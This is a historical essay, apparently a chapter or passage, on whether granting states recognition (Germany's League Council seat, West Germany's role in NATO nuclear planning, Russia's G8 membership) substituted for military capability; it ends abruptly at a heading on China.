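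The Treaty of Versailles still limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and forbade it tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Germany had the same standing as Britain and France on the Council, but its lawful armaments were far below theirs. Because the treaty had presented German disarmament as a first step towards a general limitation of arms, German diplomats had a strong argument that the other powers should either disarm towards Germany's level or let it rearm towards theirs. Meanwhile, the German army secretly tested tanks and trained pilots in the Soviet Union.

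The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. That summer Franz von Papen's government refused to continue until the other powers accepted Germany's equality of rights. On 11 December Britain, France, Italy and the United States agreed with Germany on the principle of "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". The French stressed security and the Germans equality, but the formula brought Germany back to the conference. Recognition of the principle, without additional weapons, could evidently satisfy a German government for a while. Japan, by contrast, refused in 1934 to accept nominal naval parity combined with a private promise to build less.

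Adolf Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later. In October 1933 Britain, France and the United States proposed a supervised trial period of several years before Germany could have the weapons that others had. On 14 October Hitler cited the denial of equal rights and withdrew Germany from the conference and the League.

It would be unfair to count Germany's withdrawal in 1933 as a failure of recognition, because the government that left the League was not the one that had sought the seat. Days after taking office, Hitler had told his generals that he intended to rearm and perhaps to conquer territory in the east, and no seat or declaration could have satisfied those aims. The honour did not obviously help him gain power, either. His party won only 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928, when Stresemann's policy was at its height, and broke through in 1930, after the Depression had begun.

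The years before Hitler are a better test, and in them recognition was only a moderately good substitute for arms. A permanent seat and two allied withdrawals did not stop Papen, a conservative, from leaving the conference over arms. By the end of 1932 the army had plans to field 21 divisions in a war, three times the infantry divisions the treaty allowed. The seat may even have strengthened the demand for arms, because a state formally accepted as a great power could reasonably ask why it alone should lack a great power's weapons. But the declaration of December 1932 had less than two months to work before the government changed, so nobody knows what a real agreement on equal limits would have achieved.

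### The next claimants

The renewable seats produced new grievances. China asked for the right to immediate re-election in 1928, 1930 and 1934, and each time failed to win two-thirds of the votes. It succeeded in 1936. Turkey failed in 1937, as did Spain, which was then in a civil war. A holder had to request re-election in writing and face a vote, so a refusal was public and might have caused more offence than a seat that lapsed quietly.

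Portugal complained in 1931 that regional groups and the two semi-permanent members, Poland and Spain, occupied every elected seat, leaving ten to fifteen states with no real prospect of election. The League created a tenth elected seat in 1933 and an eleventh in 1936. Even then, Portugal calculated, fourteen states would share one seat with three-year terms, so each could expect a turn once in forty-two years.

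A renewable Council seat, which ranked below a permanent one, satisfied Poland because it had never sat on the Council and had pressing reasons to take part in its discussions. Brazil already held a non-permanent seat and had publicly asked for a permanent one, so the same offer drew attention to its lower rank. The League might have avoided part of that effect by settling its rules on seats before it promised one to Germany, when a renewable term would still have looked like a promotion for Poland, Brazil and Spain.

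### The five questions

1. *What did the state want?* Germany wanted great-power rank, a revised eastern border and an end to its military restrictions. Poland wanted a voice equal to Germany's on questions affecting its territory. Brazil mainly wanted rank, and Spain wanted rank and Tangier.

2. *What did other states offer it?* Germany received a permanent seat and later a declaration of equality in principle. The others could have a renewable seat, which carried a real vote but depended on the approval of two-thirds of the Assembly.

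3. *What capability did it forgo?* None of the four gave up a capability in return for a seat. Nobody asked Poland, Spain or Brazil to do so, and Germany's military limits dated from its defeat. Germany did accept its western borders at Locarno, but that was a concession over territory, made in return for much more than a seat.

4. *How long did the bargain last?* Poland won re-election in 1935 and still held its seat in January 1938, and Spain held its renewable seat from 1928 to 1937. Germany stayed for seven years. Its secret work on forbidden weapons had begun before it joined and continued after it took its place.

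5. *What else explains the result?* Poland's fear of Germany explains its acceptance at least as well as the honour does. Spain had Moroccan business to settle, and Brazil could leave at almost no cost. The Depression and Hitler's aims account for much of what Germany did after 1930, though its demand for equal arms was older than either.

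## West Germany's seat in NATO nuclear planning

In 1966 West Germany took a seat on a NATO committee that planned the use of nuclear weapons. It never built any of its own, though it probably had the means. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, American intelligence estimated that year that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years. West Germany is therefore the strongest candidate for a state that accepted a role in place of a capability, whereas no claimant to a League Council seat in 1926 gave up a weapon in return for it. Historians disagree, however, about whether West Germany's leaders ever meant to build the bomb.

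### What the 1954 pledge covered

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer renounced the development of nuclear weapons in West Germany. According to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024), this was a precondition for rearmament and admission to NATO. *The Persistent Legacy* (Lutsch, 2015) specifies that West Germany declared it would not produce atomic, biological or chemical weapons on German soil.

That wording still allowed West Germany to receive nuclear weapons from an ally, help make them in another country or share control of someone else's. In 1957 and 1958 its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, discussed joint production with France and Italy, but Charles de Gaulle ended the project after he took power. In December 1957 NATO agreed to create a stockpile of American nuclear weapons for allied forces to deliver. West German units then trained to use them, while the warheads stayed in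 American custody.

### Security and equal standing

In *The Special Committee*, a secret memorandum from the US State Department's intelligence bureau, Hughes (1966) divided West German motives into security and status. The security motive came from geography. If NATO's defence near the border collapsed, Soviet forces would quickly occupy German territory, and even an exchange of battlefield nuclear weapons would devastate the country. West Germany had very little say over when or where the Americans would use such weapons.

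Many Europeans also doubted that an American president would risk American cities to save theirs. The United States had deepened this doubt by adopting "flexible response", a strategy that relied more on conventional forces and less on immediate nuclear retaliation. Europeans tended to see it as reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all.

West Germany feared both that the United States would use nuclear weapons too early and that it would not use them at all. A veto could address the first fear, but only nuclear weapons of its own would remove the second. When defence ministers discussed nuclear planning in Washington in February 1966, the non-nuclear members asked for a timely nuclear response to any attack and for an assurance that no one would start nuclear strikes prematurely, especially from their territory.

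The evidence on status is thinner, partly because West German officials rarely mentioned it. Hughes observed that the lack of a nuclear role set West Germany apart from the United States, Britain and France, the other members of the alliance's "big four". France openly cited prestige as a reason for its nuclear force, but Hughes thought most governments would stress security when explaining what they wanted. Kuentzel's *Bonn und die Bombe* (2014) has a section on West Germany's "nuklearer Geltungsdrang", or craving for nuclear standing.

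In June 1965 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told American officials he wished he could publish the number of American nuclear weapons in his country. According to *Memorandum of Conversation with West German chancellor Ludwig Erhard, 'Nuclear Matters'* (1965), the American ambassador replied that people often overlooked that Germany was "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world". Erhard may have wanted to impress foreigners, or just to convince West German voters that the Americans would protect them.

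### A jointly owned fleet

In the early 1960s the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles that NATO members would own jointly and man with mixed crews. The American plan of 1963 called for 25 surface ships and 200 missiles. The United States would have kept a veto over launching them, so West Germany could not have fired a missile on its own. But it would have owned part of a nuclear force and helped decide where and when to use it. According to Hughes, Bonn also valued the fleet as a further bond with the United States.

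Washington intended the fleet as a substitute for a national West German nuclear force. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question Part I* reports that President John F. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one purpose of the fleet was to make it harder for West Germany to demand a nuclear arsenal. The proposal offered West Germany a share in a nuclear capability as well as recognition.

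Few other governments wanted the fleet. France strongly opposed it, and Britain proposed its own alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force. The Soviet Union objected to any German access to nuclear weapons, and the British and others feared that giving Bonn some control over them would end any chance of a treaty with Moscow to stop their spread. American law also prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons to allies. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964. The U.S. State Department's published records show that Erhard brought him a paper a year later proposing a "hardware solution", the officials' term for some form of joint ownership, but this did not revive the idea.

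### How the seat came about

In May 1965 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a "Select Committee" of four or five defence ministers to study how allies could participate more in nuclear planning. Erhard favoured the idea, but his officials evidently valued a seat less than the fleet and worried that others would treat the committee as a substitute for it.

So many governments wanted to join the Select Committee that it became the ten-member Special Committee, which left nuclear planning to a working group of five. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had places. The Dutch minister, who wanted a place for the Netherlands, insisted on including a smaller country. The ministers drew lots for the fifth place, and Turkey won. Canada, which had also wanted to join, received places in two less important groups. Hughes thought Italy mainly wanted to belong to every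 important NATO body. This competition for places suggests that membership carried some honour regardless of what the group could do.

Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the West German defence minister, gradually softened his position. In November 1965 he told his colleagues that no country could depend entirely on others for its security and that the committee could not replace a collective nuclear force. In February 1966 he repeated that the committee alone would not satisfy his country, but did not stress the force. In April he omitted his usual reservation. In July he agreed to remove discussion of joint nuclear forces from the planned permanent group's mandate, provided the record showed that ministers could still raise the subject.

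Von Hassel may have learned to value consultation, or he may have stopped asking for something he could not get. In July William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the West German government that holding out for hardware made little sense because it was becoming increasingly unobtainable. Hughes also dated the decline in West German pressure from the spring of 1965, before the committee had met, so the seat may have contributed to the decline but cannot have started it.

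NATO's ministers created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Its seven founding members were Canada, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017). Under the American proposal, West Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States would be permanent members and the others would take turns. The alliance had just abolished the Standing Group, a military body that West Germany had never belonged to, so the new group was NATO's only inner circle.

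### What the seat gave

The table ranks what a seat might bring by how much influence it carries, starting with the least.

| Kind of benefit | What West Germany received | Real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Membership of NATO's only inner circle | Very little by itself |
| Information | American briefings on weapons, targets and plans | Some, since it made West German arguments better informed |
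| Consultation | A part in studies and guidelines on nuclear use | Moderate, but an American president could overrule it |
| Veto | None in the group, but a separate American promise in 1968 | Strong, within narrow limits |
| Own weapons | None, though its forces could deliver American ones | Independent use, which West Germany never had |

The Americans shared substantial information. In November 1965 McNamara described the American nuclear stockpiles in Europe by type and country, and gave the numbers and yields of the strategic weapons based elsewhere. At the next meeting American officials explained how they chose targets. McNamara said afterwards that he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years. He was promoting his own committee, but if he was even half right, his earlier discussions of nuclear weapons with the Europeans had achieved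 little.

Consultation gave West Germany more influence because it let the country shape plans before a crisis. At the Nuclear Planning Group's first meeting in April 1967, the West German defence minister, Gerhard Schröder, led the discussion of how countries hosting nuclear weapons should take part in planning their use. Lutsch reports that an American-West German study, which the group agreed in October 1970, became the basis of NATO's political guidelines on using nuclear forces in Europe. The study's role is the best evidence that the seat brought more than esteem. The guidelines still left the decision to use nuclear weapons with the American president.

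The Nuclear Planning Group gave no member a veto. It did the detailed work for a larger committee that advised the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, and neither body controlled the weapons. Hughes believed West Germany already helped decide on the use of tactical weapons on its territory, because the American and West German governments supposedly each held a key. Lutsch disputes this, citing a West German diplomatic telegram of 1960. If NATO's commander ordered West German aircraft to carry American nuclear weapons, Bonn had neither the right nor the means to withhold the aircraft.

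In a private letter in September 1968, Johnson promised Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger, Erhard's successor, not to order a selective release of nuclear weapons for use by West German forces if Kiesinger objected. This came closer to a veto than anything the planning group offered, but it did not cover American units firing from German soil. Lutsch stresses that West Germany never had a formal right to stop those units.

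West Germany also kept its own part in delivering nuclear weapons. Throughout the 1960s the Pentagon pressed Bonn to move its F-104G fighter-bombers, which were vulnerable on the ground, from nuclear to conventional missions. The West German government feared that Washington wanted to confine a nuclear war to Europe, and it won a compromise that left most of the squadrons with their nuclear role. Its resistance suggests that it cared about more than its committee seat.

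### From the seat to the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states and obliged every other signatory not to acquire nuclear weapons or control over them. It closed most of the gaps in West Germany's 1954 pledge. Hughes reported in 1966 that Bonn would probably accept such a treaty if it first obtained a minimum of security and status in nuclear affairs. He wrote that a permanent seat "may well suffice".

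The seat was not enough for Kiesinger's government. West Germany joined the planning group in January 1967, but Kiesinger had not approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty when he left office in 1969. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper, attributed West Germany's reluctance to an unspoken wish not to give up access to nuclear weapons forever without some prospect that Moscow would relax its opposition to German reunification. Washington tried to meet Bonn's objections. The papers for *The President's Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral)* (1967) included West German suggestions that American negotiators had put into the draft treaty.

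Strauss, by then finance minister, led the opposition because he feared that the treaty would leave Germany "boxed in" (Payne 2026, *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*). Other governments remained suspicious. British officials were alarmed in March 1969 when senior Frenchmen told them that West Germany had secret plutonium projects (Bollfrass, *Strategic Gossip*). Rumours from a rival prove little about West German plans, but they show that two years in the planning group had not convinced West Germany's allies that it would stay non-nuclear.

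Willy Brandt, the foreign minister and chief supporter of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, became chancellor after the September 1969 election, and his government signed the treaty in November. Ratification took until 1975, partly because West Germany and its European partners first had to settle how international inspectors would work with Euratom, the European agency that already monitored their nuclear plants.

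West Germany already had the seat under Kiesinger, so the seat cannot explain why the country signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The change of government explains the timing much better. But the seat may have made signing easier, since Brandt could point out that West Germany would keep a voice in NATO's nuclear planning after renouncing nuclear weapons.

### The guarantee, the threats and the Soviet Union

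The strongest rival explanation is the American security guarantee, which Lutsch considers indispensable. He argues that West German governments neither intended to "go nuclear" nor had an interest in doing so, and that they sought more influence inside NATO because breaking with the United States would have been suicidal. If he is right, West Germany gave up no weapons programme in return for its seat. Its discussions with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958 cast some doubt on his conclusion, although they were far from producing an arsenal.

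A security guarantee does not always stop an ally from wanting nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from the history of West Germany between 1954 and 1969 that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the argument convincing. He notes that twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection, and that West Germany did so under perhaps the strongest commitment the United States had ever made. In Gerzhoy's theory, the threat works only if the ally depends heavily on its protector and believes it will stay protected if it complies.

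American threats to leave were real. In 1963, after Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with de Gaulle, the Kennedy administration warned Bonn that it could lose American protection if it formed an independent bloc with France. By 1965 Erhard and McNamara were arguing about the "offset" payments Bonn made to help cover the cost of American troops. That quarrel was mainly about money, but it reminded West German leaders that the troops might leave. Such threats could also have made a West German bomb more attractive.

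Scholars disagree about how much the threats mattered. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka holds that American coercion did less than people assume, while troops stationed in allied countries reassured allies and economic or technological dependence restrained them. Miller himself notes that West Germany showed renewed interest in nuclear weapons when Johnson abandoned the Multilateral Force. This suggests that West Germany wanted a share in nuclear decisions as well as American troops and promises. The planning group met part of that demand after the Multilateral Force had failed, so the seat replaced that force more clearly than it replaced a West German bomb.

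Soviet pressure discouraged a West German bomb from the start. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) emphasises West Germany's vulnerability to a preventive Soviet attack, which would have been greatest while it was still building its first weapons. Hughes likewise expected a West German programme to provoke both superpowers and leave the country less secure. By the mid-1960s, fear of war had eased, and many West Germans hoped for agreements with Eastern Europe that a dispute over nuclear hardware would have endangered. Détente therefore explains both the weaker demand for the fleet and Brandt's readiness to sign.

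The seat would almost certainly not have been enough without the guarantee. It mattered because it let West Germany influence how the United States would use its weapons to defend the country, and if the Americans had withdrawn that protection, there would have been nothing to plan. India, which had no comparable guarantee, refused the same treaty and later tested weapons of its own. It is harder to say whether the guarantee would have been enough without the seat. West German leaders had been uneasy when they had protection but little say in it, and consultation probably made the protection more credible to them.

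### The five questions

1. *What did the state want?* Before the United States offered a seat, West Germany wanted assurance that its ally would neither abandon it nor fight a nuclear war across its territory without consulting it. It also wanted equal standing with Britain and France, though its leaders seldom admitted this. Whether it wanted a bomb of its own remains in dispute.

2. *What did other states offer it?* They offered a share in a nuclear fleet and then dropped the plan. West Germany received a lasting place in the planning group, information, a part in drafting guidelines and, by separate letter, a limited promise to respect the chancellor's objection. It also had American troops and a nuclear guarantee throughout.

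3. *What capability did it forgo?* It gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, which it probably had the technical means to do. There is no good evidence that it gave up an active weapons programme. It kept aircraft and missiles that could deliver American warheads.

4. *How long did the bargain last?* Germany has remained without nuclear weapons of its own, and the planning group still exists. The restraint began with the pledge of 1954, twelve years before the seat. The seat's limits became plain after 2009, when the German government sought the removal of the last American nuclear weapons from its soil. In 2012 the allies, Germany among them, agreed to keep such weapons in Europe unless Russia made reciprocal cuts. Payne's title shows that analysts are again asking whether Germany will rely on Washington.

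5. *What else explains the result?* The guarantee explains most of it, together with the danger of a Soviet attack on any West German programme. American pressure and the hope of better relations with the East also contributed, and Brandt's election explains the date of the signature. The seat probably made dependence on the United States easier to accept, which is a real but smaller achievement.

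## Russia's admission to the G8, and the theory that recognition calms rivals

In 1997 the G7, a yearly meeting of the leaders of seven rich democracies, included the Russian president, and NATO agreed to consult Russia in a new joint council. That year NATO also invited three of Moscow's former allies, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, to join. West Germany had taken its seat in nuclear planning under an American guarantee. Russia had no such guarantee, so its case shows more clearly what recognition can do without one. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine and lost its place at the summits.

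The case is also relevant to the best-known argument for offering recognition to rivals, which the political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko developed from the histories of Russia and China.

### Three strategies for a better standing

Larson and Shevchenko's *Status Seekers* (2010) explains the foreign policies of China and Russia with social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to, so they want their own group to compare well with others. When it compares badly, they look for a way to improve the comparison. Larson and Shevchenko apply this to states and distinguish three strategies for improving status.

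| Strategy | What the state does | When to expect it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Imitates higher-ranking states in the hope that they will admit it | The higher club looks open | Catherine the Great's attempts to westernise Russia |
| Competition | Tries to equal or beat them in the field where they lead | The club looks closed, and its lead looks undeserved or shaky | China's missile tests in the Taiwan Strait in the 1990s |
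| Creativity | Seeks distinction in a different field, or a new view of what counts as an achievement | The club looks closed, but its lead looks secure | China's sponsorship of talks on North Korea's nuclear programme |

Creativity is the strategy that comes closest to substituting recognition for material capability. In earlier work, Larson and Shevchenko interpreted Mikhail Gorbachev's "new thinking" as an example. In their reading, he offered arms cuts and common security in the hope that the Soviet Union would become a moral and political leader, and so keep the same rank as the United States without matching its economy or technology. But the Soviet economy could hardly bear the cost of the arms race, so Gorbachev had good reason to cut weapons anyway. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, before anyone could learn whether the new rank would last.

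According to Larson and Shevchenko's *Prestige Matters*, a 2010 policy brief from International Security, the Clinton administration in the 1990s made Russian and Chinese entry to prestigious institutions depend on progress towards democracy and free markets. Both states were frustrated by their exclusion and tried to compete. China's missile tests frightened its neighbours, and Russia found no partners for an alliance against the United States. Both then concluded that American primacy was secure and turned to creativity, seeking status outside geopolitical competition.

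In the 2000s, China joined multilateral organisations, proposed a free trade area with Southeast Asia and supported American counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001. President George W. Bush responded with formal summits and strategic dialogues between senior officials. Recognition may have made China a more agreeable partner, but this record does not show that it gave up any capability. Its military budget grew rapidly throughout the decade, and it now has more warships than any other country.

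### What the theory recommends

In their policy brief, Larson and Shevchenko apply the theory by recommending that the United States treat China and Russia as political equals through summits, strategic partnerships and regular high-level consultation. They also recommend that it share leading roles with the two states in new bodies on matters such as energy security or the development of Central Asia, and that the two states take more responsibility for common problems in return. Because each state wants to keep a distinct identity, Larson and Shevchenko argue that Washington should not require them to become Western democracies and that integrating them into NATO or the G8 is impractical.

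The theory's proponents never claimed that a G8 seat would satisfy Russia, so some of what happened later does not count against it. But they also list exclusion from the G7 among the blows to Russian prestige in the 1990s, which implies that admission should have helped at least a little.

The recommendations also include ending NATO's admission of states in "Russia's area of historic interest". This would have closed the alliance to Ukraine and Georgia, whereas hosting a strategic dialogue takes some officials' time. If Washington had followed all the advice and Russia had remained peaceful, nobody could have known whether the respect or the limit on NATO enlargement was the reason.

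### What Washington offered at Helsinki

When Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited Yeltsin in October 1993, he described a Partnership for Peace open to every former Soviet and Eastern bloc state, with NATO enlargement only a distant possibility. James Goldgeier, who worked in the Clinton administration, writes in *Bill and Boris* (2018) that Yeltsin called the plan a stroke of genius because it meant "partnership for all and not new membership for some". Clinton had assured Yeltsin that enlargement would be slow, partly to avoid damaging his chances in the 1996 election. Goldgeier adds that Yeltsin lost his temper at a European summit in late 1994, when he believed Clinton had broken that promise.

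When Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997, NATO was less than four months from inviting new members. The Clinton Presidential Library's *Trip Book-POTUS Trip to Helsinki for Clinton/Yeltsin Summit, March 20-21, 1997* (2026) contains the briefing papers Clinton's staff prepared for him. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, expected Yeltsin to care a great deal about "the message and the political theater" but to need some substantive success too. Officials wrote that Yeltsin looked to the summit to reaffirm "his status as an engaged leader of a great power".

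Berger also expected requests for a place in a G8 and for relief from the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a Cold War law that denied normal trade terms to communist states that restricted emigration. He advised that Clinton could "lean forward" on the G8 but that the amendment was "more difficult". Only Congress could lift it, while a place at the summits needed only the agreement of a few other leaders. Congress did not lift the amendment for Russia until 2012, in a law that also imposed sanctions on Russian officials.

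Strobe Talbott, Clinton's main adviser on Russia, recalls in his memoir *The Russia Hand* (2002) that the president wanted Yeltsin to see other institutions opening to Russia while Washington pressed him over NATO. Clinton had made a similar point publicly in February, when, according to the Jamestown Foundation, he told reporters that he wanted a NATO agreement that would give Russia "a leading role in European security affairs" to calm its worries about enlargement.

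According to the White House's declassified record, *Afternoon Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997), Yeltsin warned that people might call the American economic package "sort of a bribe" to make Russia accept NATO enlargement. Clinton answered that the investment would bring jobs to Americans and was in no way a bribe. He also proposed that neither of them use the word "concessions" with the press. At the news conference, RFE/RL reported, Clinton announced a much larger role for Russia at the June summit in Denver, which he called "a group of eight meeting".

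Some of those involved deny that the seats were compensation. Vershbow (2019), an American official who worked on the policy, describes the growth of NATO and the partnership with Russia as two pillars of one European security system. This is plausible for the council, since NATO needed some way of dealing with Russia whether or not it grew. Clinton had also backed Yeltsin since 1993, including on an International Monetary Fund loan of $10.2 billion in 1996. The G8 place looks more like compensation, given what Talbott remembered and when Clinton offered it.

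Talbott also argued that the West should do nothing to weaken NATO's ability to deal with the worst while it worked for the best, according to the Wilson Center's *The Strobe Talbott Papers at the State Department's Virtual Reading Room*. In a 1995 article, he defended enlargement partly as insurance in case Russia turned hostile. A Russian leader who read that article could reasonably doubt how much the partnership was worth.

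### What Yeltsin asked for

The White House's *Morning Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997) is the best evidence of what Russia wanted before it received anything. In the meeting, Yeltsin called the coming agreement with NATO "a forced step" and listed his conditions.

| Yeltsin's request | What he obtained |
|---|---|
| A legally binding agreement signed by all 16 allies | A political declaration, the NATO–Russia Founding Act |
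| No NATO decisions that disregard Russia's concerns | A joint council for consultation, without a veto |
| No nuclear or conventional arms moved into new member states | A statement that NATO had no intention, plan or reason to station nuclear weapons there, and looser language on other forces |
| No former Soviet republics in NATO, "especially Ukraine" | A refusal |

Yeltsin gradually reduced his demands on NATO membership for former Soviet republics. He first suggested an unpublished verbal gentlemen's agreement that none would join. When Clinton refused, Yeltsin asked him to promise in private, without even their closest aides, that NATO would admit none of them in the near future. Finally, he asked Clinton to agree that they would not be "in the first waves". Clinton replied that Congress would find out even if they spoke in a closet, and that a secret promise would leave "a larger NATO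 waiting for Russia to do something bad" and frighten the smaller states that Russia claimed it wanted to reassure.

Yeltsin's request for a secret pledge is hard to explain as a wish for honour, because a state's rank depends on what others believe, and a promise nobody else knows about cannot raise it. He evidently wanted Ukraine and the other former Soviet republics to stay outside NATO, whether or not Russia got any credit for it. His domestic troubles do not fully explain the request either, since he could hardly have defended himself in parliament with a promise he had to keep secret.

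Yeltsin's other remarks that morning do concern rank. He said that Russia's relations with the former Soviet republics "should be like yours within NATO", and he compared American naval manoeuvres near Crimea to Russia training people in Cuba. He was claiming for Russia what he thought the United States already had, a region where its leadership was accepted and rival forces stayed away. This fits well with Ward's later work on accommodation, which stresses the rights that come with rank. By that standard, giving Russia a G8 seat while refusing it on Ukraine signalled that Russia's most important claim was invalid.

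NATO's leaders and Yeltsin signed the Founding Act in Paris in May 1997. Declassified UK, a news site that campaigns against British foreign policy and draws on government files, describes the Act as a public relations exercise that Yeltsin had requested. That may be too dismissive, because the Act set up regular meetings. Berger had already judged that Moscow knew it could not stop the invitations and wanted a deal while its bargaining power was greatest. Russia received its honours for accepting a NATO enlargement that would have happened without its consent.

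### Kosovo and the celebration in Cologne

In March 1999, twelve days after the three new members joined, NATO began to bomb Serbia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. It did so without authorisation from the UN Security Council, where Russia would have used its veto, and the joint council gave Russia no means of stopping the war. Yeltsin told Clinton that he had worked hard to turn Russians towards the West and now stood to lose all that.

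Straus reports in *NATO* that by the end of the war, Moscow was inclined to depict the Founding Act and the council as a fraud. This reaction shows that Russia saw little value in consultation that did not affect the decision. It also suggests that Russia had expected more than the text promised, since the Act expressly gave neither side a veto over the other.

The G8 seat did give the Americans some influence. In June, after Serbia had agreed to withdraw, Russian troops unexpectedly occupied the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, ahead of NATO's forces. An angry Clinton told Yeltsin that the coming G8 summit in Cologne should have celebrated Russia's part in the peace, and that the dispute now put that celebration at risk. Goldgeier counts Yeltsin's wish to be celebrated by his G8 colleagues among the key reasons the two sides settled the dispute, along with Russia's weakness and Yeltsin's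 friendship with Clinton.

Russia's concession over Kosovo is the clearest instance of an honour changing its behaviour. The concession covered only the terms on which a small force would serve there, and the honour was only days away. The honour also mattered to Yeltsin personally, and he resigned six months later.

### Partnership again, and Munich

Boris Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, sought recognition again after the attacks of September 2001 by presenting Russia as an equal partner in the war on terror. According to International Security's brief, Russia then shared intelligence, let American aircraft cross its territory and accepted American bases in Central Asia. It closed an electronic intelligence station in Cuba and a naval base in Vietnam. It also reacted calmly when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences, and when NATO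 admitted the three Baltic states.

Larson and Shevchenko treat this episode as their best evidence, since Russia cooperated while it hoped for equal treatment and stopped when that hope faded. Parts of it have more ordinary explanations. Russia was short of money for the bases, the Taliban had long been a danger to its friends in Central Asia, and Putin could not have kept the Baltic states out of NATO in any case. But he could have obstructed the Americans in Central Asia, and he chose to help them.

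NATO replaced the old council in 2002 with a NATO–Russia Council, in which Russia was to sit as an equal partner. *The NATO-Russia Council*, a Norwegian thesis on how well it worked, describes it as the main forum for contact and security discussions between them. But Larson and Shevchenko argue that the Bush administration never treated Russia as a partner, much less an equal. It invaded Iraq, a former Soviet client, without consulting Moscow, supported the "colour revolutions" that brought pro-Western governments to power in Georgia and Ukraine, and criticised Putin's retreat from democracy.

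Russia chaired the G8 for the first time in 2006 and hosted the other leaders in St Petersburg that July. At the Munich security conference in February 2007, Putin denounced a world with one master. The National Security Archive compares the speech with Yeltsin's outburst of 1994 and notes that Russia's grievances had grown from NATO's enlargement to include Iraq and the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Putin had accepted the end of that treaty without much protest five years earlier.

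The angriest Russian speech in years thus came seven months after Russia hosted the summit, the greatest honour the G8 could offer. The timing does not show that the summit caused the speech. But recognition by seven other leaders evidently did not make up for American actions that Putin regarded as slights or threats, and Russia had meanwhile grown richer from oil and was in a stronger position to object.

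### Georgia and Crimea

In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would become members, without giving a date. That August Russia went to war with Georgia. NATO suspended meetings of its joint council with Russia until the following year, but Russia kept its place in the G8.

Dmitri Medvedev, then Russia's president, claimed a sphere of "privileged interest" among Russia's neighbours and proposed a new European security treaty. Larson and Shevchenko urged the West to take the proposal seriously, because it would treat Russia as an equal partner. The Heritage Foundation's *Russia's Proposed New European Security Treaty* described the draft as closer to a veto. One article would in effect have prevented NATO from growing without Russia's consent, and others would have let any two signatories call repeated conferences about a dispute. Heritage is a conservative American think tank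 with little sympathy for Moscow, but its reading is consistent with what Yeltsin had asked for in Helsinki.

Russia held the G8 chair again in 2014 and was preparing to host the leaders at Sochi in June. In February Ukraine's president, who was friendly to Moscow, fled after months of protests, and Russian troops took control of Crimea. Russia annexed it in March. On 24 March the other seven members suspended Russia, and later held their summit in Brussels without it. Russia annexed Crimea despite the prospect of losing the chair and the summit, and kept it after losing them.

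In *Containment Beyond the Cold War*, the historian Sarotte reports that Putin justified the takeover as a response to NATO's military infrastructure on Russia's borders. She thinks Washington enlarged NATO in a way that aggravated Moscow as much as possible and helped Russian reactionaries, though she does not consider enlargement itself a mistake. The National Security Archive's researchers, quoted in the magazine *Responsible Statecraft*, likewise concluded that the American policies of enlargement and engagement often collided and left lasting scars on Yeltsin. Neither view implies that a more prestigious seat for Russia would have solved the problem. A slower or different enlargement might have helped, but that would have been a change in policy rather than an honour.

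### Whether seizing Crimea raised Russia's rank

A state that cares about rank has a reason to give up a summit seat if fighting brings it more status. Røren argues in *The Belligerent Bear* (2023) that the status a state gains from fighting depends on whose esteem it wants. He describes world politics as a set of clubs, each with its own "status order", meaning the standards by which its members rank one another. One club may admire a successful use of force that another condemns.

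Røren treated the United States as the chief gatekeeper of the great-power club and read American opinion pieces about the great powers from 2010 to 2019. Before 2014, writers portrayed Russia as a fallen superpower that wanted great-power rank and would never regain it. After Russia annexed Crimea, they wrote about a revived empire, and by 2019 they commonly grouped Russia with the United States and China as the three rival great powers. Many of the same writers condemned the annexation. Røren regards this as a hard test for his argument, because Americans had little reason to grant an old adversary a higher rank.

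He compares this with Russia's standing in two other clubs, the UN Security Council and the G8. Its standing in the Security Council did not change, because its legal privileges protected it and the other members needed its cooperation. The G8 expelled it for breaking shared rules. After the annexation, Russia therefore lost the honour it had received in 1997 but kept its legal privileges, and Americans saw it as ranking higher among the great powers.

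Røren's evidence is limited because newspaper columnists' views may differ from their governments', and a writer who calls Russia a rival may be expressing fear rather than esteem. The change could also reflect a new estimate of Russia's military capability. Ward's statistical work found no general gain in status from starting disputes, which is another reason to be cautious about a single case. Still, if Putin mainly wanted Washington to take Russia seriously as a military power, membership in a club of wealthy democracies could not have given him that.

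### Why China took fewer risks

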